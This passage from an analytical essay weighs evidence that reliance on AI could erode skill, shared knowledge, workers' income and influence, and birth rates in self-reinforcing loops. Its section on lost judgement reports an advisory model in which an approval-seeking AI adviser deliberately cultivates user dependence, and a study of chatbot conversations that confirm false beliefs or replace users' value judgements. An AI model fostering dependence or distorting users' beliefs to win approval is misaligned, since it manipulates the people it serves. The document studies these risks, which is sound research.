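The threshold therefore doesn't depend on Park and colleagues' particular learning curve, but it does depend on how people make decisions. The people in Lambiotte's model copy whoever earns more today, without considering what they themselves would earn after switching. When Lambiotte let them occasionally try the other option at random, the range with two stable outcomes narrowed, and it disappeared if people stuck with each choice for long enough. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also finds that small differences in starting skill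 or reliance can lead to different long-run results. Agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume that reliance erodes skill and that people rely on AI more when it outperforms them.

### How accurate advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a threshold that could remain even after the AI was gone. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. The doctor has a reason to care about learning about the patient, but the benefit of the added knowledge goes almost entirely to other people. If AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and medical knowledge loses that contribution.

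General knowledge also makes it worthwhile to study particular cases, because a list of symptoms is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease. As general knowledge decays, effort pays less, and people contribute less still. In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge X changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + C) + S

C is how much people's efforts add to knowledge each period, and S is how much the world changes over that period, which makes old knowledge less useful. Suppose S is 0.1 and the stock of knowledge, X, is 5. If people add 5 each period, X stays at 5. If AI leads them to add only 3, X drops to about 4.4 after one period and would settle near 4.2 if they kept adding 3. But in the model, people add even less as X falls, because they have less reason to try when they know less.

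Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it also cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The question is whether people cut their effort by more than that:

| Elasticity of effort | Effort people still make after knowledge halves | Effort needed to maintain what is left | Result |
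|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Knowledge recovers |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Borderline |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 | Knowledge heads for zero |

If the elasticity is above 4 and AI isn't too accurate, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of shared general knowledge and one with none, and a threshold between them. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the level of knowledge in the better outcome until the threshold and that level meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting level, and its long-run amount drops suddenly instead of gradually. If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such collapse, but very accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge and, past some level of accuracy, leaves people worse off.

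With an elasticity above 4, the threshold exists even when AI accuracy is zero. It is then a real counterpart of the Allee threshold, because if knowledge had fallen below it, switching off every AI system would not stop the decline.

But the model also implies that a society with almost no general knowledge could never have built up more, yet people did so long before AI. Perhaps effort was less elastic in the fields that mattered, or curiosity and teaching sustained effort in ways the model leaves out.

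The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the form of the equations. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues show that it becomes 8 if people's contributions to general knowledge fall only half as steeply, in percentage terms, as their effort does. They also assume that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, and they describe the analysis as "purely theoretical".

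Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the elasticity the model's "unmeasured linchpin". They expect it to vary a lot, because licences, legal liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning, while people whom nobody checks may stop. They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as the program AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility too, and find that the worst outcome is then a low level of knowledge instead of none, though AI advice would still discourage human effort.

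Kallel and El Louadi name several findings that would count against the theory, including that people use the time AI saves them to produce other shared knowledge, or that AI advice stays good for many years in fields that rely on it heavily. The second test applies better to their own version of the theory, in which AI advice gets worse as shared knowledge decays. In the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the advice stays accurate even as people lose the general knowledge they need to benefit from it.

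Better pooling of what people learn is the policy that most clearly helps in the model. It raises the stock of knowledge, encourages effort and lets society tolerate more accurate AI. But the returns diminish quickly. When pooling is already extensive, doubling the AI accuracy that society can tolerate requires squaring the scale of pooling, for example from a thousand contributors to a million.

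Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a limit on the accuracy of AI advice. A regulator would suspend the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. The suspension works only if knowledge hasn't already fallen too low to recover without AI. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that such a cap is practical, because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would struggle to check compliance abroad. They see more promise in pooling and in rules for particular professions.

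The case for a threshold is weakest in a third model. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) link human thinking, the quality of data and the capability of AI models trained on that data. They report that the system tips into decline above a critical level of reliance on AI. But for any fixed level of reliance, their equations are linear and have a single resting point, which is always stable. The system therefore has no second state to tip into, and its resting point moves smoothly as reliance grows. The reported critical level is where the simulated curve bends most. Wu and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework and say they haven't validated it quantitatively.

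None of these thresholds comes from an observed collapse. The models show that ordinary behaviour could produce a point of no return, but not whether one exists or where it lies. To look for one, researchers would mainly have to measure how fast people relearn and how sharply they cut their effort.

### Slower recovery as a warning

People might still notice a threshold approaching without knowing where it is. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. The population in the earlier Allee example, which can't survive extra mortality above 0.2025 a year, shows this effect. The last column of the table shows the correlation between one year's count and the next when small random shocks keep disturbing the population, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one.

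| Extra mortality per year | Time to make up half of a small loss | Correlation between yearly counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 0.41 |
| 0.11 | 16 months | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | about 11.5 years | 0.94 |

At an extra mortality of 0.20, the population still settles at 600 animals and might look safe from a count alone, but its slow recovery from disturbances shows that it is in danger. Because the effects of each disturbance last longer, they accumulate and the counts vary more. Researchers therefore look for rising correlation between successive counts and rising variance as early-warning signals, which they can detect without knowing what is putting the population at risk.

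*Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (Drake and Griffen, 2010) compared laboratory populations of water fleas (*Daphnia*) in gradually worsening conditions with others in a stable environment. Four statistical indicators showed signs of the approaching tipping point as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the populations reached it. Combining indicators improved the predictions.

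The comparison populations were important to this success. All the populations were still settling down when the experiment began, and those early changes obscured the signals when the researchers looked only at the declining populations. Drake and Griffen concluded that a reliable warning needs good data from before conditions begin to worsen.

### False alarms and missed collapses

The results for honey bees were much less encouraging. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked whether a bee colony can have the right kind of tipping point, whether anyone could detect the signals in realistic data, and whether the signals would predict which colonies collapse.

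Three models of bee colonies had a point of no return, tipping into collapse as more foraging bees died. Theory predicts critical slowing down before that kind of transition, but in simulations, a year of readings never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. In runs of more than 27 years, signals became significant after about 1,600 days if readings were less than 100 days apart. That is more than four years, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two.

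Prediction was even less successful. The researchers used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Variance and correlation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy ones. Without the healthy hives for comparison, the warning signs might have appeared to work.

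The researchers scored how well each signal separated the two groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. Correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and hive temperature is only an indirect measure of a colony's strength.

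Warnings can fail for several reasons. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists abrupt changes without detectable warning, warnings that no abrupt change follows, and persistent random disturbances that look like critical slowing down. Recessions and political moods last for years, so they could easily produce such false signals in social data. A society also has many interacting variables, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, much later than a one-variable model would suggest.

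Whether slower recovery gives warning also depends on the type of tipping. Critical slowing down comes before tipping in which slowly worsening conditions remove the stable state, which *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes from tipping caused by random shocks or by the speed of change. The fire on Martha's Vineyard was a random shock, and an AI takeover might be another, so slower recovery would not warn of either.

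If AI progresses quickly, people could also pass a threshold well before they see adoption jump. When Lambiotte raised b very slowly in simulations with occasional random switching, half the population had adopted AI by the time b reached 0.86, just above the tipping point of 0.82. When b rose about 30 times as fast, adoption didn't reach half until b was 1.11. If people reconsider their habits weekly, that faster rise from 0.1 to 1.2 would take about two years.

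### What a warning system for society would need

Park and colleagues suggest looking for early-warning signals in measures of human skill. Researchers would first have to test people without AI, because AI can keep the quality of their everyday work high while their own ability declines. Lambiotte's results imply that researchers should also record the skill of AI users and non-users separately, since two populations with the same overall average can be heading in opposite directions.

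Existing tests are far too infrequent to show whether recovery is slowing. The school scores that Park and colleagues used, for example, come from only seven rounds in 19 years. A useful record would need many readings within the time people take to relearn a skill, continued over several years. Researchers could also measure recovery directly, for instance by recording how well a company's staff coped when an AI service failed and how soon they returned to their earlier standard. If each similar failure took longer to overcome than the last, that would be stronger evidence than a rise in variance.

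Comparison groups would be harder to find than they were for water fleas. Few workplaces are untouched by AI tools, and in many occupations it is already too late to collect data from before the tools arrived. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing companies and regions that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Researchers could measure how often people in each group publish solutions, write documentation or work without assistance. They should also count the people who stop contributing altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi expect those departures to do more to drive a collapse than a small drop in everyone's effort would.

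Such data could still mislead if people had moved their discussions elsewhere. Programmers asked about a quarter fewer questions on the public website Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Their shared knowledge may have shrunk, or they may have been sharing it in private chats and private company documents. Telling the two apart would require access to some of those records.

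Researchers would also have to follow many occupations, including ones that stay healthy, to learn how often an alarm is false. Even then, the system might do little better than the hive thermometers. Proverbio and colleagues think a modestly accurate alarm a few weeks early could still help a beekeeper act before the colony fails. Governments could likewise respond to a doubtful alarm by having people practise regularly without AI, which would reduce output somewhat but is easy to stop. They would need much better evidence to justify suspending AI advice across a whole profession, and by the time they had it, knowledge might already be too low to recover.

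## Do the data show losses feeding one another?

A warning system that tracks one skill in one occupation could miss a decline that spreads from wages to politics and back. The compounding model and the theory of gradual disempowerment both depend on losses in one area causing losses in another. In the simplest version, AI does more of the paid work, so workers receive a smaller share of a country's income. As their share falls, they lose political influence, governments restrain employers less, and employers automate more. People who rely on AI also lose skill, which makes them easier to replace.

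Any of these steps could be real without the others, and the losses could happen together only because AI causes all of them.

### From AI to labour income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income.

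Pay can rise even as workers' share of income falls, if total income grows fast enough. Total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But workers may have gained nothing in the previous quarter. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation.

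Economists more often use a measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which leaves out government and farms and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Labor's share by this measure reached a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The earlier figures here come from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*, and Fortune (2026).

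| Quarter | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 54.6% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Most of this 11-point fall came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The share averaged 55.6% from the start of the decade to late 2025. Even if AI alone had caused the whole drop from that average to 52.8%, it would account for about a quarter of the fall since 2000.

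Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, thinks AI had contributed nothing to the fall in labour's share of income by early 2026. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he points out that the official measure counts import duties and similar taxes as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive that money. Suppose output is 100, these taxes take 8 and workers get 60. If taxes rise to 10 and workers and owners split the rest as before, workers get 58.7, so their measured share falls by more than a point without any shift towards owners. Customs duties have surged recently, and when Prakken excludes such taxes, he finds that labour's share hasn't fallen since ChatGPT came out.

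Prakken does take the danger seriously. He calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of AI agents replacing workers. He bases this on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap labour for capital when their relative cost changes. Suppose workers get 60% of income, and the cost of capital relative to labour then halves. With an elasticity of 1, employers use twice as much capital per worker, and the split stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much, and labour's share drops to about 43%. AI agents are close substitutes for some workers, so they should raise the elasticity.

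His figures stop at the first quarter of 2026, just before the share fell by another 0.9 points. Inflation is another possible explanation for that drop, since oil had pushed up prices in the spring and summer. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein (econjared) explains that labour's share falls whenever inflation rises relative to pay, all else equal. He also warns that the share could rise because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind, so it is a crude measure of ordinary workers' bargaining power.

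Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that labour's share of income since the pandemic had followed roughly the path it took around recessions before 2000, rising in the downturn and falling in the recovery. Between 2019 and 2024, the fall came entirely from changes within the 14 sectors they examined, not from growth in sectors that employ fewer people. The same was true of the two previous recessions. These findings don't rule out AI, which could produce the same pattern by replacing people within each industry, but they show that AI isn't needed to explain the pattern.

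Two other economists also date the change to before the AI boom. Daco attributes the productivity gains behind it mostly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic.

Other figures from late 2026 don't look like mass replacement of workers. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, HRD America reported. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter, which is close to the average since the 1940s. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, by the Census Bureau's count. Counting workers gives higher figures. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of South Korean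 workers used generative AI for their jobs. Neither number measures how much work AI does, because someone who drafts one email a month with it counts the same as someone who has handed over most of their job. Use was also highest among well-paid professionals, so a simple comparison of users' and non-users' wages would make AI appear to raise pay.

Studies of individual workers give better evidence of cause and effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found almost no effect on either up to 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of workers aged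 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers held steady. Interest rates rose and the technology industry's hiring spree ended at about the same time. The researchers tried to remove such influences by comparing workers within the same company, but this can't exclude every cause that affects some jobs more than others.

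Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view in November. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence of AI adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. On this evidence, AI explains little of the fall in labour's share up to early 2026. Nobody has yet separated AI's effect from the other causes of the steeper drop since then.

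### From income to political influence

The fall in labour's share since 2000, whatever its cause, could help to test the next link. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but the official measure has been well below that for years. If a smaller share reduces people's political influence, some of that loss should already be visible.

Political influence is hard to measure. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, it found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham and colleagues, 2017) replied that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of those questions, and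 that the rich got their way on 53% of those 185, only slightly more often than the middle class. Both papers compare people at different incomes, and neither shows whether workers lose influence when their share of income falls.

For evidence that losses feed one another, writers on AI mostly rely on the comparison with oil states. Michael Ross made the best-known statistical case that oil harms democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. But bad government may instead cause dependence on oil, by preventing other industries from developing.

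Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals, and some of their results pointed the other way. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did harm democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits in many countries, and governments gained control of the money when they nationalised the industry.

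If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends as much on who collects the income as on where it comes from. AI profits now go mainly to companies, and the US government still relies largely on taxing its people. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, and corporate income taxes about a tenth. Some of the individual income tax falls on investments, but the United States is far from being a rentier state. A rising share of revenue from AI companies would be an early sign of the change Kulveit and colleagues fear.

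Laura Paler tested part of the mechanism directly in an experiment reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). She ran a public information campaign with about 1,900 people in an Indonesian district, leading some to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and act against it. This supports the idea that taxpayers are harder to ignore, though the experiment measured what people do after a single campaign, not what happens to a country over decades.

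Economic loss has also increased workers' influence in the past. The Industrial Revolution destroyed many people's livelihoods, and Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries built welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution. He doubts that elites would make the same bargain with people whose work they no longer needed. His prediction is plausible, but it concerns conditions that have never existed.

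AI companies' political spending is easier to observe. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. These sums are large for a new industry, but Leading the Future's $125 million is about 1.4% of the $8.9 billion that the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets estimates the 2022 federal midterms cost.

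The spending shows that money from AI is entering politics. It doesn't show that the money buys results, or that the companies earned it by replacing workers, since much of it came from investors. The midterm elections of November 2026 are some evidence against the link. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide them, so voters could still punish politicians despite the industry's money.

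### From reliance to lost skill and judgement

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

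A fall of that size matters for patients, but lost skill may not be the reason for it. The study had no comparison centres without AI and no random assignment of patients to examinations with or without it. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That would be odd if deskilling were the only cause, because randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or a heavier workload affected every examination.

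Randomised experiments give firmer results, but they concern learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

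These studies support the assumption in Park and colleagues' model that people learn from tasks they do themselves. None of them followed people long enough to show how fast they would recover, which determines whether the loss lasts.

Lost judgement is harder to test than lost skill. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used an AI classifier to screen about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The classifier looked for conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality (for example by confirming a false theory), replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values (for example by sending a personal message the AI had written).

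| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

At the highest of these rates, the sample would contain about 1,150 severe cases. That is a tiny share of conversations, but many people use chatbots every day. The potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't say why. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study isn't independent of the theory.

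The rates measure how often conversations could disempower someone, and in most cases nobody knows whether they did. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be giving up a decision or just saving time. To show that people's judgement had weakened, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly without AI.

The study also found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on the AI's value judgements or scripts, which suggests that some of them regretted it. Ratings did not drop in this way when people had acted on false beliefs.

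High ratings could create a feedback loop of their own if developers train models to win approval. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk to someone. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes each round like this:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the person goes from following none of the advice to following about 53% of it after ten rounds, and eventually about two-thirds. Once the messages stop building reliance, it halves in about 14 rounds. There is no point of no return in this equation, and what keeps reliance high is the adviser's incentive to maintain it.

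That incentive depends on how long the relationship lasts, because building reliance lowers the adviser's approval now but increases its influence later. In one of Oberman's examples, the approval-maximising strategy is to leave reliance alone in sessions of 15 rounds but cultivate it in sessions of 16. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive. The model contains no field data. It also assumes that people's unaided ability stays the same, which Oberman names as a limitation. If that ability declined, people who stopped following the advice would be less able to manage without it.

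### Does the loop close?

Even good evidence for all three links wouldn't complete the loop, because two return links would still be missing. Lost influence would have to speed up automation, and lost skill would have to lower people's pay or give employers another reason to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a shortage of trained people to encourage automation. Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic possibility in which people's productivity collapses because they have fewer successful people to learn from, and AI replaces them even in work they used to do better.

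| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers workers' share of income | National accounts, payroll and tax records | The fall is measured, but AI's part looks small up to early 2026 |
| Lower income reduces influence | Oil states, opinion and policy in the United States | Rests mostly on analogy |
| Reliance erodes skill and judgement | One before-and-after study of doctors, experiments on learning, chatbot conversations | Skill measured in a few tasks over short periods, lost judgement not measured |
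| Lost influence speeds up automation | Companies' political spending | Untested |
| Lost skill lowers pay or speeds up automation | None | Untested |

The loop could also exist but die out, like the job losses in the earlier example of a town. Suppose researchers could put income, influence and automation on a common scale, and each of the three links between them passed on 70% of a loss. Multiplying the three links together, a 10-point loss of income would lead to a further loss of only 3.4 points, and the total would settle at about 15. If each link passed on 90%, the total would settle at about 37. Researchers could therefore find a strong effect at every link even though each round of losses was smaller than the last.

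A shorter loop might run through the economy alone. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a "displacement spiral" that operates through labour's share of income. Workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do, so moving income from workers to owners can weaken demand. As evidence, the paper cites a fall in how often money changes hands in the US economy, from 2.19 times a year in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. But this number also falls when the money supply grows quickly, as it did in 2020. Data from the third quarter of 2026 fit the spiral poorly. Labour's share of income was at a record low, yet consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

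To tell whether losses feed one another or share a common cause, researchers would need places where AI arrived early for reasons unrelated to local wages or politics. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo took a similar approach to industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to separate the technology's effect from local conditions. One more robot per thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

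A study of AI could start the same way and then follow each place over time. Researchers would check whether a fall in labour income came before a loss of influence, measured for example by how often legislators voted as local workers wanted. Finally, they would test whether places that had lost influence then automated faster than their mix of industries predicted. This would be the deciding test, because a common cause would not produce that extra acceleration. If those places instead elected politicians who slowed automation, the feedback would be balancing.

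The other test is to take the AI away and see how people perform. Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, apparently in part because many of them got around the ban. They had also had ChatGPT for only four months, which is little time to lose programming skills. A similar interruption today would come after four years of use, and researchers could learn much more from it if they recorded which programmers worked without AI.

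## Would falling human numbers join the loop, and could it end in extinction?

Income, influence and skill can all fall while the number of people keeps growing. In a literal extinction vortex, the number of people must also fall, and each fall must make the next more likely. Lo and Zhao's model contains such a loop only because they assumed that AI activity affects human population growth. Data on births give a rough check on that assumption.

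### How fast births are falling

Without migration, a population replaces itself in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. The world average fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the research institute IISD's summary of United Nations figures. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls only to 10.2 billion by 2100. The United Nations still listed that edition as its flagship report in 2026.

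According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056, three decades earlier. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that they think global fertility is probably already below replacement. Even the present fertility level is uncertain because many countries don't register every birth. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) collected 55,194 fertility estimates since 1950, about two-thirds of them calculated indirectly from censuses and surveys.

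Fertility is much lower in most rich countries. American women averaged a record low of 1.6 births in 2024 (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026, *Declining Birth Rates in the US*). *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) puts South Korea, Singapore and China at or below one birth per woman. Nearly all of this decline came before generative AI, so AI would add to an existing trend.

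### The low-fertility trap

Demographers have their own theory of self-reinforcing decline. In *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa (2006) described three mechanisms that could keep pushing births down in Europe. They presented the trap as a hypothesis to test and said they didn't necessarily believe that fertility would continue to fall.

The first mechanism is that fewer births today mean fewer potential mothers in about 30 years, and so fewer births then, even if each woman has as many children as before. The second is that young people who grow up among small families may come to see a small family as ideal, and then have even fewer children themselves. The third is that an ageing population may bring slower economic growth and cuts to young people's future benefits, while their parents' prosperity has led them to expect a high standard of living. If they can't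 afford the life they expected, they may postpone having children or have fewer.

Only the second and third resemble an Allee effect, because they lower births per woman. With the first alone, a population shrinks by the same percentage each generation, whatever its size.

Even if ideal family size and births do form a feedback loop, it might not drive births to zero. Suppose people always have three-quarters as many children as they consider ideal, starting with an ideal of two and an average of 1.5. If each generation adopted the previous generation's actual family size as its ideal, births per woman would fall to about 1.1, then 0.8, and so on towards zero. If the new ideal instead lay halfway between two and the family size people saw around them, births per woman would settle at 1.2. The population would still shrink, but not at an ever-increasing rate.

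Lutz and his co-authors had some evidence for the second mechanism. In 2001, young women in German-speaking countries, where births had fallen early, put the ideal number of children at only 1.7 on average. Across western Europe, young people were also more likely to want a single child in regions where the older generation had few children. But those figures came from one survey, and regions differ in many other ways.

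Later surveys mostly contradicted the idea. *Two Is Best?* (Sobotka and Beaujouan, 2014) analysed 168 surveys from 37 European countries between 1979 and 2012 and found that a two-child ideal had become nearly universal among women. Urban China may be an exception. People there report ideal family sizes below replacement level, but researchers debate whether the answers are genuine after decades of restrictive family planning (Chen and Gietel-Basten, 2023, *How genuine are sub-replacement ideal family sizes in urban China?*).

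Ideals may have started to change since then. Hotchkiss and Partey found a dramatic drop in the desire for children among American women of Generation Z, born from the late 1990s, but not in any earlier generation. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) found that people increasingly reject the belief that women or men need children to be fulfilled, and that this contributed more than any other attitude to the fall in the number of children people intend to have.

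These findings show that preferences can fall, but the trap also requires low fertility to have caused the fall, which is doubtful in the United States. Fertility there was close to replacement until about 2007, when most of Generation Z had already been born, so few of them grew up in a country of unusually small families. *The Empathy Channel in Fertility* proposes a more immediate mechanism, in which being around babies makes people want babies and having fewer around weakens that desire. The model is theoretical, and the effect would have to be strong to produce a spiral.

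The best test of the supposed trap is the record of countries that entered it, which shows that very low fertility is hard to escape for long. Ciganda and colleagues found 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

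Low fertility need not keep falling. Ciganda and colleagues trained a neural network on the histories of 230 countries and territories, without building in an assumption of either recovery or collapse. In its forecasts, fertility tends to fall when it is above about 1.5 children per woman and to rise slightly when it is below. In a vortex, the decline would speed up at the lowest levels, whereas this pattern looks more like balancing feedback around a level too low to sustain the population. But the forecasts run only to 2038, and the researchers warn that even the small recoveries may be optimistic.

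### What AI might do to births

AI would most plausibly reduce births by making it harder for young people to start careers, which American payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 may suggest is happening. This would widen the gap between the life people expect and the one they can afford. No study has yet measured this effect, but several have examined an earlier form of automation.

In *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) linked population registers from 1994 to 2017 to the spread of industrial robots. On average, workers' exposure to robots was only weakly associated with births, marriages and divorces. Among people with low or medium education, greater exposure was associated with fewer births, fewer marriages and more divorces. Among the highly educated, the association was neutral or positive. The researchers also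 used data on robot adoption in other countries, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done in their study of American jobs. They concluded that robots could explain little of Sweden's fall from 1.98 births per woman in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) found that US regions more exposed to robots had more divorce and cohabitation and fewer births within marriage, but no change in overall fertility.

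Generative AI might have a larger effect than robots did because it can do the work of graduates, who mostly gained from robots. In Sweden, graduates' gains partly offset other workers' losses, and generative AI could remove that offset. This is an inference from how robots affected families. Governments could weaken the effect by supporting young people's incomes.

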